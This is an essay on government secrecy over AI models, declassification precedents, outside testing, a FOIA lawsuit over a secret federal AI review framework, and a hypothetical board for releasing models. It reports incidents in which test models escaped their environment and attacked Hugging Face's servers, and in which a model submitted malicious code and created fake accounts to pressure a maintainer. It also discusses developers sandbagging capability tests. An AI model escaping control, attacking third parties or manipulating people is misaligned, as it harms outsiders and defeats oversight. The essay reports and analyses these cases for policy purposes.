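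| Laser fusion results | More than 20 years for some work | Department of Energy | A new secretary and foreign researchers' publications | Work related to weapons |
| Ghidra | More than a decade | NSA | Rival tools, recruitment and outside help | How the NSA used it |
| GCHQ's public-key work | 23 to 27 years | GCHQ | Others had published the methods long before | GCHQ's other secret cryptography |

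Secret technology was safer to release once it was obsolete or had a public equivalent, but someone inside government still had to want it released. The last CORONA satellite flew in 1972, yet the program's photographs stayed secret until 1995. GCHQ waited 20 years after RSA became public to disclose its own version. Gore and O'Leary had the rank to push past objections. The NSA released Skipjack and Ghidra without a famous sponsor, but both releases helped the agency do its own work.

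An AI model could become obsolete, or a comparable model could become publicly available, much sooner than happened with satellites. The model might remain secret anyway if releasing it didn't help anyone with the power to release it. Release would be more likely if many companies needed the model to work with the military, as was the case with Skipjack, or if a senior official wanted scientists to use it. Without such a person, a model could end up like the CORONA photographs before 1992, which were still secret even though they were harmless.

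Demand from scientists helped bring about the release, but they couldn't ask for specific photographs they had never seen. They had to persuade officials that this kind of archive would be useful. Researchers who want a secret AI model released may likewise have to argue from a general description of its abilities.

### How far these cases apply to weights

The releases of CORONA and Skipjack provide little evidence that officials would publish a powerful AI model. A 1965 satellite photograph of a missile base can reveal what the government knew, but it can't perform tasks. A good cipher is fairly safe to publish because cryptographers design it to stay secure as long as the key is secret, even if an enemy knows exactly how it works. But anyone who has a model's weights can use them to write software, answer questions or plan an attack, and the government can't recall the weights after releasing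 them.

Ghidra is better evidence because it is a working tool that can help attackers. But similar tools were already on sale, so it added little to what attackers could already do. Its release therefore doesn't show that officials would publish a model that could do something new.

Old photographs can become more valuable with time, because nobody can now photograph a village or glacier as it was in 1965, whereas a general-purpose model soon goes out of date. A specialised model might stay useful for longer if nobody could repeat the experiments behind its training data, though the data might then be more useful to science than the model.

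All five cases are successes, which makes release look more likely than it is. The public knows about Skipjack because the NSA released it. If the agency considered releasing 20 other ciphers in the same period and refused, outsiders would probably never find out. The Department of Defense said Skipjack and KEA were the first algorithms of this kind the NSA had declassified and made commercially available. The NSA was then 45 years old and must have designed many others.

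The scientific benefits of successful releases are also easier to see. Archaeologists publish papers about forts they find in old photographs, but not about photographs that turn out to be useless or archives they never knew existed. Five releases might be a tenth of the secret technology that agencies seriously considered publishing, or far less than a hundredth. Nobody outside government can tell which, because agencies don't publish a list of what they refused to release.

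## What secrecy costs outside scrutiny

When a government keeps a model secret, outsiders can neither use it nor check it. With a public model, they can repeat the developer's tests, look for faults the developer missed, and dispute its claims.

Outside testing can show that a model performs much worse than its developer reported. Epic, a company that sells software to American hospitals, offers a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. The researchers measured how often the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63. At the usual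 alert setting, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Epic later overhauled the model. The researchers didn't need the model's code or weights, because they could compare its warnings with what happened to the patients.

Outsiders can also investigate accidents. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over secret AI rules, recounts that OpenAI published a 37-page report within about six weeks, and that the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 transcripts. The groups found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

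How much of this work stops depends on what the government keeps secret. If an agency runs an unaltered commercial model on a classified network, outsiders can still test the public version, but they can't see whether analysts trust its answers too much when choosing targets. If the agency has fine-tuned the model, outsiders can test the original but not the changes, which may have introduced new faults. If the agency built the model itself, outsiders can't test it at all.

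The agency's own staff can still test a secret model, but there are far fewer of them than there are outsiders who could test a public one. Suppose each tester has a 1 percent chance of noticing a certain fault. Ten independent testers would have about a 10 percent chance of finding it, and 500 would have more than a 99 percent chance. Real testers duplicate some of each other's work, and cleared staff may be better at spotting faults that matter to the agency. But cleared staff are likely to share the builders' assumptions, and outsiders often find faults by trying things that no one inside had considered.

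### The double black box

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House national security lawyer, describes two obstacles to oversight. The first black box is the AI system, because even its developers often can't explain why it gave a particular answer. The second is the national security agency that uses it, because the public and most of Congress can't see what the agency does. Deeks argues that together they make it much harder to ensure that officials act lawfully, have good reasons for their decisions, and answer for their mistakes.

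Secrecy and opacity are each easier to scrutinize alone than together. If a bank uses an opaque model to refuse loans, reporters and regulators can compare the people it accepts with the people it rejects. If a spy agency uses a simple written rule, a judge with access to secrets can read the rule and decide whether it is legal. But if the agency uses an opaque model, even a judge with that access may find no rule to read.

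The NSA had a similar problem with much simpler software. In 2006 a secret court let it collect Americans' phone records in bulk, on condition that it searched them only for numbers with a reasonably suspected link to terrorism. The NSA also ran an automatic system that compared each day's new records with an "alert list" of phone numbers. Documents declassified in 2013 show that in January 2009 only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list had met the court's standard, although the NSA had told the court that they all did. The NSA later said that no single person had fully understood how the system worked. The judges had relied on the NSA's description for more than two years and learned of the error only because government lawyers noticed and reported it.

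Human judgements, like a model's outputs, are hard to explain. An experienced analyst may be unable to say why a report seems false, and nobody can rerun the analyst's judgement with one detail changed. A tester can do this with a model thousands of times, changing a suspect's nationality, for example, to see whether the answer changes. A secret model could therefore be easier to check than the officials who use it. This only helps if someone with access runs the tests and has no reason to hide the results.

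### Who can check a secret model

Several groups can examine classified programmes on the public's behalf.

| Group | What it can check | What it usually can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general | Whether staff followed the rules, kept records and ran the required tests | Whether the model works as claimed, unless they hire technical experts |
| Congressional committees | Cost, purpose, legal basis and serious failures | Individual decisions, or anything the agency doesn't mention |
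| Courts | Whether a particular use was lawful | Uses that nobody knows enough about to challenge |
| Cleared outside experts | The model itself, if the agency gives them enough access and time | Questions outside the task the agency set them |

Inspectors general can usually demand secret records, and they sometimes publish redacted reports. But the defense secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating certain sensitive matters, though the secretary must tell Congress. Inspectors general also have less job security than the law is meant to give them. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025, and a federal judge later ruled that this was unlawful but didn't reinstate them.

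Congress can investigate a secret program thoroughly, but it can take years. Staff of the Senate intelligence committee read more than six million pages of records about the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. The CIA had claimed that its harsh methods were an effective way to get intelligence. The staff concluded that they were not, which the CIA disputed. The review began in 2009, and the committee published a summary in December 2014. Most of the full report is still secret. An investigation that long would outlast several generations of AI models. Few congressional staff could evaluate a model themselves, and unless the agency holding it agrees, they can't show a classified model to a university researcher who could.

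Courts depend on someone bringing a case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it couldn't show that the government was certain to intercept their communications. Someone wrongly flagged as a security risk by a secret model would have similar difficulty proving that the model had affected them. The government can also ask a judge to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, has been able to appoint outside advisers with security clearances since 2015, but it still hears most cases with only the government present.

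Experts with security clearances come closest to replacing public testers. In 1993, the US government had five outside cryptographers examine the secret design of the Skipjack cipher, and they found no serious weakness. They were right, but critics could not check the finding for themselves. A team evaluating a secret model would face the same doubts unless it could publish enough detail for others to check its reasoning.

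The company that supplied the original model might also notice a problem, particularly if its cleared staff help run the model. But the company depends on the agency for business, and objecting can be risky. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) wrote for Protect Democracy that the administration had retaliated against AI companies for setting limits on how their technology could be used.

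All the groups that check governments' AI models work better when the public can see part of what they are checking. If a journalist finds a fault in the public version of a model, a committee can ask whether the secret version has it too.

### The secret framework for testing company models

The best recent example of secrecy limiting outside scrutiny of AI is the government's testing of company models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It ordered officials to develop "a classified benchmarking process" to measure how good AI models are at hacking and related tasks. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

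The order also called for a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, companies could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government would help choose those partners. The order ruled out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence for new models.

Ten days later the Commerce Department showed that it could stop a release by other means. It gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with an export-control directive, and Anthropic suspended access to two of its models worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, but the episode gave companies reason to take the voluntary framework seriously. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggested that Congress consider how such actions might affect companies'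 compliance.

On 3 August the White House announced that its AI framework was complete but wouldn't describe it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The tests and the thresholds for covered models were classified but the framework was not, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). An unnamed White House official agreed that the framework was unclassified, but added "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

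Some details leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, officials told companies that the framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. The framework excluded open models and didn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), of 9 September, reported that the framework had no process for companies to tell the public about real-world incidents that their models caused before release. The Hugging Face break-in was such an incident. Even the companies that attended the meetings were working largely from memory of the text.

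### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. It also asked who was taking part, on what terms, and under what legal authority. On 1 September it sued the White House science office, the Commerce and Treasury departments, and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cybersecurity policy from the White House.

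In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), Protect Democracy asked the court to speed up the request. It argued that a ruling at the normal pace would come too late to matter because new models were going through the review every few weeks. California legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones, and businesses were investing under rules they couldn't read.

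The government soon produced 132 pages from the White House science office. According to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), almost all of them were blank. The pages showed that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions, but very little else. That same month, the government and Protect Democracy reached an agreement in the case, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record.

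On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite the September agreement. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government had found 30 records with a total of 60 pages:

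- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, which the government cited as the record covering its legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, naming the trusted partners approved for early access to a model.

The government justified withholding the framework by citing the exemption for internal deliberations and legal advice, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the exemption for national security. The national security claim is hard to reconcile with the White House official's remark in August, because that exemption applies only to information that officials have properly classified.

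The official may have been wrong, the framework may repeat some of the classified thresholds, or someone may have classified the framework after Protect Democracy asked for it, as the rules sometimes allow. The letter's wording doesn't settle the matter, because "grave damage to national security" isn't the standard for either Secret or Top Secret.

A judge could resolve this easily by reading the seven pages in private and asking who classified them and when. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's claims by 6 November, and the framework still appears to be secret.

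### Reasons for secrecy, and the replies

The White House has not publicly explained why it kept the framework private, and it did not respond when Semafor asked. But there are good arguments for keeping at least some of this material secret.

The best-known reason for keeping a test secret is that it stops working when the people being tested have seen the questions. Developers usually want high scores, and a model trained on the questions can do well without having the underlying skill. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer might want a low score instead. Suppose the test has 100 hacking tasks and the government reviews any model that solves at least 60. A company whose model solves 62 could train it to fail three of those and avoid a month's delay. The review is voluntary, so the company could also decline it, but it might prefer to look cooperative.

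Publishing the tests could also help foreign governments and criminals. A realistic hacking test may include software flaws that nobody has fixed yet. The tasks the NSA considers difficult could reveal what its own hackers can and can't do. A spy who wanted to steal an unreleased model could use the list of trusted partners to choose which companies to break into. Companies may also be more willing to discuss a model's weaknesses if they know competitors won't hear about them.

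Protect Democracy accepts much of this. It wanted to know how the review works, who takes part and what gives the government the authority to run it, but did not ask for the classified tests or thresholds. The government can explain the process without revealing the tests. The argument about cheating is an especially weak reason to keep the framework secret, because the companies with the most to gain from cheating have already been briefed on it.

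Smaller companies may suffer most. Semafor reported concern that companies outside the briefings might not volunteer for a review they knew little about. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers had largely missed the preview and that a coalition of groups from left and right wanted the framework published. The critics included people who disagree about how strictly to regulate AI. Fortune (2026) quoted Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, as saying, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." It also quoted Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who feared the secret process would be more "arbitrary and burdensome" than President Biden's policy.

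The case for secrecy is convincing for the test questions, fairly good for the names of the trusted partners, and much weaker for the procedures. If a few lines of the framework would reveal a threshold, officials could black out those lines and release the rest, but they decided that no part of the seven pages could be released.

The framework concerns secret tests of models that companies own and usually intend to sell. Once a company releases one of these models, anyone can test it and compare the results with the company's claims. The case therefore doesn't show that the government has classified any model's weights or that it would refuse to release a model of its own. Nor does it show that the secret tests are bad, since they may be excellent even though outsiders can't judge their quality.

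Protect Democracy's request for the framework shows how officials recently treated a much easier request than one for a secret model. The framework is short, reviewers can read every line, and a White House official had described it as unclassified. Protect Democracy knew that it existed, asked for it by name and had lawyers ready to sue. After nearly three months, it had received none of the text. Someone who asked for a weights file would have a weaker case on each of these points.

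### Evaluators who can publish

A government can test for dangerous abilities and still publish what it finds. AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, regularly publishes results, including embarrassing ones. In July 2026, during one of AISI's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. It described the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

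AISI then replayed the scenario with changes. Telling the model that its target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test didn't reduce the rate of attacks. When AISI asked the model separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said that they were being tested. Other researchers can use these results to design better tests, and users of the model can decide whether to give it internet access. If AISI had classified the incident, the public would not have known about the model's behaviour or the institute's own mistake.

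CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, tests models before release and tells the public about their capabilities, according to Gizmodo. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the government's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency.

Companies have started to give some outside evaluators unusually good access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to bank examiners, government inspectors who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't stop METR from publishing them. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR and three other organisations. All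 four can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported in December that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. This agreement is separate from the secret framework. The public will learn much more from these auditors if the companies let them publish their findings.

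These arrangements have weaknesses. An AI company invites its evaluators and can withdraw the invitation, whereas a bank can't refuse its examiners. Even a narrow redaction may remove the most important sentence in a report. But readers at least know that the evaluator examined the model, what kind of access the evaluator had, and whether the evaluator was satisfied. Nothing prevents a government agency from giving cleared outsiders a similar right to publish about a secret model, with only the secrets redacted.

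### The NSA's unexplained numbers

Secrecy can also damage trust in work that turns out to be sound. One example is a set of numbers that the NSA supplied for a US cryptography standard adopted in 2000. The standard used elliptic curves, a kind of equation that computers use to protect messages and check digital signatures. Some curves are much weaker than others, so users have to trust the people who choose them.

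The NSA generated its curves from long numbers called seeds. It put each seed through a public calculation that is practically impossible to run backwards, so it couldn't choose a weak curve and then work out a seed to match. Anyone could repeat the calculation and confirm that a seed produced its curve. But the NSA didn't explain where the seeds came from. If it had secretly known of a weakness that affected one curve in a million, it could have tried a few million seeds and kept one that produced a weak curve.

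This suspicion became more plausible in 2013, when leaked documents suggested that the NSA had hidden a backdoor in a different standard, one for generating random numbers. NIST withdrew that standard the next year. Bruce Schneier, the cryptographer who had analysed Skipjack, wrote of elliptic-curve systems, "I no longer trust the constants." Some developers preferred newer curves whose designers had explained each choice, although speed was also a reason to switch.

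People tried for years to find the origin of the seeds. They followed an NSA employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase, and in 2023 Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, offered a bounty for the answer. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that one of its internal models had found the origin in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that took its starting value from the computer's clock. Valsorda reproduced the result. This makes a backdoor much less likely, because an engineer who just needed random numbers might have produced them this way.

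The curves were probably not rigged, but people had reason to doubt them for 26 years because nobody had published a short explanation. The employee's mistaken memory suggests that the NSA may not have had a good record of its own. An agency that builds a secret AI model could avoid some of this distrust by recording how it trained and tested the model and publishing as much of that record as it safely can.

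Even that might not be enough for a model. Outsiders could settle the question about the curves because the seeds and the calculation were public, so they could check any proposed answer. If an agency publishes an account of a secret model but withholds the weights, outsiders have nothing to check the account against.

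## Choosing between full release, partial release and continued secrecy

An agency that can't safely publish a model's weights can still choose among several forms of partial release. Some help scientists use the model, and others help people check what the government is doing with it.

### The choices, from least to most open

The least open choice is to keep the model secret and set a date to review that decision. Outsiders get nothing in the meantime, and the model file can still leak or be stolen. This approach fails when a busy official renews the classification each year without running any tests. An agency could prevent this by letting the classification lapse unless someone repeats the tests and signs the result.

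An official who can declassify a model can also lower its classification, for instance from Top Secret to Secret. More soldiers and contractors could then use it, and some would notice faults, but more people could also leak it. The public would still have no access, and an agency might count the change as openness and take no further steps toward release.

The agency could let outside researchers with security clearances test the model thoroughly and perhaps publish a redacted report. Under US Executive Order 13526, the researchers would need a favourable background decision, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need-to-know", meaning that the government needs them to have access for its own work. An agency may waive the last condition for historians, but the order has no similar waiver for scientists. A chemist who wanted to use a secret model for university research would therefore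 probably have to become a consultant to the agency. Many AI researchers are foreign citizens and couldn't easily get a clearance.

Cleared access also fails if the agency picks only friendly experts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests that research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the government's secret cyber tests of company models. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and don't depend on money from AI companies. They would be less independent when judging a Pentagon model, because they work under Pentagon contracts.

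Publishing only test results lets outsiders compare the secret model with public ones and gives Congress something specific to ask about, but it doesn't let anyone use the model for research. Detailed results may also reveal what the agency's systems miss, so officials will prefer a summary, which can easily make the model look better than it is. Suppose an agency runs 20 tests, and its model beats the best public model on 11 and does much worse on the other nine. "Outperformed public models on most tests" would be true but misleading. The agency should choose the tests in advance, publish the failures too, and have an outside expert with a security clearance confirm that the summary is fair.

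With supervised queries, outsiders send questions and the agency checks each answer before releasing it. Scientists could get predictions for their own problems, and critics could change one detail of a question to see whether the answer changes. Neither group could fine-tune the model or study its weights. A patient user might piece a secret together from many harmless answers, but slow review is the more likely problem. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each answer, 10,000 answers take 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks.

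An agency can retrain a model without the secret data and release that unclassified version, which gives scientists nearly everything they would get from the original. Executive Order 13526 already directs classifiers to prepare a product that can circulate in unclassified form "whenever practicable", though an agency can always argue that retraining isn't practicable. The new version might still have a dangerous ability, or it might be so much weaker that nobody wants it. It is also a poor tool for oversight, because outsiders would be studying a different model from the one the government uses. If the secret data biased the original against people from one country, the public version might not show that bias.

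Publishing the full weights allows the most scrutiny and scientific use, but it also carries the most risk because nobody can take them back. The weights alone may still be less useful than hoped, because they are hard to use or check without the program that runs them and a description of how the agency trained the model.

### When the public interest outweighs secrecy

Publishing a model would sometimes do some damage but help the public more. Executive Order 13526 presumes that such information should stay secret, but in "some exceptional cases" the head of the agency or its senior official for classified information may decide that the public interest outweighs the damage and declassify it. This decision is discretionary, and the rule gives nobody a right to challenge it in court.

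The order doesn't define the public interest, as the Congressional Research Service points out. One old CIA regulation did set limits. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *32 C.F.R. Part 1902*, the question arose only if secrecy could be expected to do one of six things:

- put someone's life in danger
- harm public health and safety
- impede law enforcement
- impede Congress's investigations or oversight
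- obstruct the fair administration of justice
- deprive the public of information it needed for decisions of critical national importance.

The list doesn't include scientific progress, so a model that could design better alloys probably wouldn't have qualified, though one that could find new antibiotics might have qualified on health grounds.

It is also unclear how an outsider can get an official to consider the question. In late 2016, the Federation of American Scientists' *On Declassification of “Properly Classified” Information* complained that there was no formal way to raise it, and that mandatory review didn't cover information that still met the standard for secrecy. The Congressional Research Service is more hopeful, treating mandatory review as one route to a public-interest decision. The order's text better supports the complaint, because it requires agencies to declassify only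 what no longer meets the standard in these reviews. A requester can ask the agency head to weigh the public interest, but nothing clearly obliges the agency head to answer.

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often officials have used the rule. The best-known release that resembles a use of it came in July 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked documents about the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, released court orders and other papers about the programme. His office's announcement, *DNI Clapper Declassifies and Releases Telephone Metadata Collection Documents*, gave the public interest as the reason but didn't cite the balancing rule.

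Clapper released more documents in September. In *DNI Clapper Declassifies Intelligence Community Documents Regarding Collection Under Section 501*, he presented them as proof that the government found and corrected its mistakes. He also maintained that the documents had been properly classified, so he was probably releasing valid secrets for the public's benefit. But President Obama had told him in June to release as much as possible. According to Techdirt (2013), the Justice Department had also agreed just a week earlier to hand over hundreds of pages, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for them. If the public had never heard of a model, no leak, lawsuit or presidential order would push the government to release it.

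The Moynihan Commission wanted this kind of weighing to be routine. Relyea records that the Commission aimed for disclosure wherever the drawbacks of keeping a secret outweighed the benefits. Someone would have to weigh these regularly, preferably someone outside the agency that chose secrecy.

### How the government decides about software flaws

Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, the United States already has a standing board that weighs whether to disclose zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws unknown to the software's maker. The NSA can use such a flaw to break into a foreign computer, but criminals who find it can break into an American hospital. If the government tells the maker, the maker can fix the flaw, but the NSA loses a way in.

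Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes the board and its procedure. Its members include the CIA, the NSA, US Cyber Command and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and State. They follow these steps:

1. The agency that finds a flaw sends a description to the board's secretariat and recommends disclosing it or keeping it.
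2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day. They have five days to say how each choice would affect their work.
3. If the agencies disagree, experts can argue the case and the board votes.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency has seven business days to carry it out. If the board chooses secrecy, it looks at the flaw again every year, or within one business day of learning that criminals or a foreign government are using it.

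The board can also choose something between full disclosure and secrecy, such as warning only selected organisations or limiting how the government uses the flaw.

A revised charter, published in 2017, put the public's interest first unless there was a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. According to a law firm's summary, *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*, members have to consider four groups of interests: defence against attack, intelligence and law enforcement, commerce, and relations with other countries.

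The government publishes few figures. ODNI's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, of which 29 were new to the board and ten had come before it in earlier years. The report doesn't give the number of flaws the board kept secret, and the intelligence agencies don't track how many of the 39 the makers fixed. The government used to claim that it disclosed more than 90 percent of the flaws it reviewed. For that to hold in 2023, the board could have kept at most four flaws secret, which the published figures can't confirm or rule out.

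Still, ten of the flaws disclosed that year, about a quarter of the total, came from reopening an earlier decision. The annual review does sometimes change the result, which is encouraging. The number of renewals is secret, so nobody outside government can tell how often this happens.

Critics have found several other weaknesses:

- **Gaps.** Flaws that an agency buys under a nondisclosure agreement, or gets from a foreign government under certain arrangements, don't go through the review. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, objected that the procedure for exceptions was itself classified.
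- **Membership.** Every member represents a government agency, and nobody outside government has a seat.
- **Weak legal basis.** Congress requires reports on the process but hasn't put the process itself into law, so a president can change it. From 2010 to 2013, agencies largely ignored it.
- **Guesswork.** Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zero Day that there is no reliable formula for judging how dangerous a flaw is. Even the software's maker may not know how many medical devices or banking machines contain it.

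Schwartz and Knake, who had both worked on cybersecurity policy at the White House, proposed fixes for some of these problems in *Government's Role in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2016). They wanted an executive order binding every agency (summarised in Schneier on Security's *Report on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, 2016) and public criteria for decisions. They also thought the government could publish how many flaws it kept, and for how long, without revealing how it found them. Hennessey replied in *Vulnerabilities Equities Reform That Makes Everyone (And No One) Happy* (2016) that some of their proposals were useful and others would be counterproductive. Britain and Australia have since published their own procedures, according to *It's Time to Reform the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities*.

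AI is now straining the process further. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argued in September that AI will find so many flaws that the US process has to change.

### What a board for models would need

Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, a review starts without a request from outside government, and the agency that holds the secret has to argue its case to other agencies. The rules for classified documents mostly lack both features. The appeals panel for those documents, ISCAP, also has members from several agencies, but it mostly waits for someone to appeal.

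The process is hard to copy for models mainly because disclosing a flaw usually makes it less dangerous, since the maker can then fix it. Publishing a model's weights doesn't make the model less dangerous, and the government can't fix other people's copies. The strong preference for disclosure that makes sense for flaws would therefore be reckless for weights. A board for models could instead presume that the public should get test results and an unclassified version, and demand much stronger evidence before releasing the original.

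Five days would be far too short to review a model and decide whether to release it. Reviewers might need 90 days to search for memorised secrets and measure dangerous abilities, and the board might need another 30 to decide. The board also couldn't review every model if agencies fine-tune hundreds. Agencies could register all of them, and the board could review one from each group of similar models every year, plus any model that outsiders ask it to review.

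The membership would have to change too, because most agencies in the present process either exploit flaws or defend against them. A board for models would need members who can represent science, perhaps from the National Science Foundation, and at least one outsider with a security clearance and a vote. The people who run the tests shouldn't also set the pass mark, which is why *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* criticises the NSA's role in testing company models.

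The hardest change would be letting the board overrule an agency. If the board decided by majority vote, an agency whose secrets went into a model would lose the veto it now has. An agency that feared for an informant's life could still appeal to the President, but with a deadline. The President could create such a board by amending Executive Order 13526, although a statute would be harder for a successor to undo. Restricted Data would stay outside the board's power unless Congress changed the Atomic Energy Act.

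A board might just add delay, and a board full of security officials might vote for secrecy every time. If the board published yearly totals, the public could at least see how many models it had reviewed, how many it had released in some form, and how long it had withheld the rest. It would also help to let the developer publish an unclassified version by default if no agency gave written reasons against it within 120 days.

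### An invented case

Suppose a Department of Energy laboratory builds a model called Kiln, which predicts how long metal alloys last under heat and stress. All the facts and numbers in this case are invented:

- The laboratory started from an open-weight model whose licence lets anyone publish altered versions.
- It fine-tuned the model on 40,000 of its own unclassified test reports and 6,000 Secret Air Force reports on cracked jet engine parts.
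- None of the reports contain Restricted Data or information from an ally. The laboratory's own reports also contain no trade secrets or export-controlled data.
- The laboratory finished Kiln on 1 June 2027 and marked the weights Secret because of the Air Force reports.
- In September 2028, university researchers who had heard about Kiln in a public talk ask for the weights. They want to design cheaper alloys for power-station turbines.
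- A board like the one described above exists.

The licence allows publication, so the board orders tests. It also has the laboratory retrain the model without the Air Force reports, which takes three weeks.

| Test | Kiln | Retrained version | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicting an alloy's working life | 12% | 15% | 27% |
| Secret passages that testers recovered | 11 | 0 | 0 |
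| What outsiders could work out about the Air Force | Its engines have a weak coating | Nothing useful | Nothing useful |

The Department of Energy wants to publish Kiln itself. It argues that 11 passages are a tiny share of the 6,000 reports, that most of them describe old engines, and that the model would save years of laboratory work.

The Air Force refuses to release the model because one of the 11 passages gives the temperature at which a blade in a current fighter's engine cracks, and aircraft that will fly until 2045 still have the weak coating. It also opposes releasing the retrained version, because foreign engine makers could use it as easily as American universities.

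The Air Force is right to oppose releasing the original model, because the worst of the recovered passages reveals information that no public model does. That matters more than how many passages were recovered. The Air Force's case against releasing the retrained version is weaker. That version would give a foreign company some help, since the error falls from 27 to 15 percent, but the help comes from unclassified reports on ordinary alloys, and the Air Force can't describe any specific damage that would follow.

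The public-interest rule doesn't change the answer, because the researchers can get most of the benefit without the original. Kiln cuts the best public model's error by 15 percentage points and the retrained version cuts it by 12, or four-fifths as much. This weakens any argument the researchers could make that cheaper electricity is worth the risk to the fighter.

In January 2029 the board votes to publish the retrained weights, along with the test results for both versions. Kiln stays Secret, and the board will review it again in a year. Two of the university researchers already have clearances, so the board hires them to compare the two versions and report any faults that the Air Force data introduced. The researchers download the retrained model in February, five months after they asked.

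Under the current rules, the Department of Energy would have referred the request to the Air Force, whose refusal would have blocked the release of the weights. An appeal to ISCAP could then have taken ten years or more. The laboratory could have retrained the model on its own initiative, since the new version contained no Air Force data, but no one would have been required to pay for the work or even consider it.

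### If the model can also find software flaws

Now suppose the laboratory had also trained Kiln to write and repair simulation software, using 200,000 of its own unclassified bug fixes. Testers hide 50 flaws in copies of the software that controls factories and power stations. Kiln finds 31, the retrained version 30, the best open-weight model 18, and the best closed commercial model 33.

Removing the Air Force reports no longer solves the problem, because the dangerous ability came from harmless data. The Air Force has little reason left to object, but the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security now oppose release. The Department of Energy replies, correctly, that a commercial model already does better. But the company hosts that model and can block suspicious requests, so the fairer comparison is with the open-weight model, which finds only 18.

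The laboratory could also leave out the bug fixes. This third version finds 18 flaws, as many as the best open-weight model, but it is worse at running simulations, and its error in predicting an alloy's working life rises to 20 percent. It still provides nearly half of Kiln's improvement over public models. The board publishes this version's weights and lets the university researchers query the stronger retrained version, while staff check that the questions and answers concern alloys.

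The board could also give the stronger version to people who defend power stations. Anthropic did something similar in 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft and to about 40 other organisations that look after critical software (*Policy Pulse*, 2026). The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, and more than 99 percent of them were still unfixed when Anthropic disclosed this. Early access therefore helps defenders only if they can fix flaws quickly. A new government clearinghouse called Gold Eagle could help organisations decide which flaws to fix first, although experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said the government had promised too much. Any new flaws that Kiln found in real software during the tests would go through the Vulnerabilities Equities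 Process.

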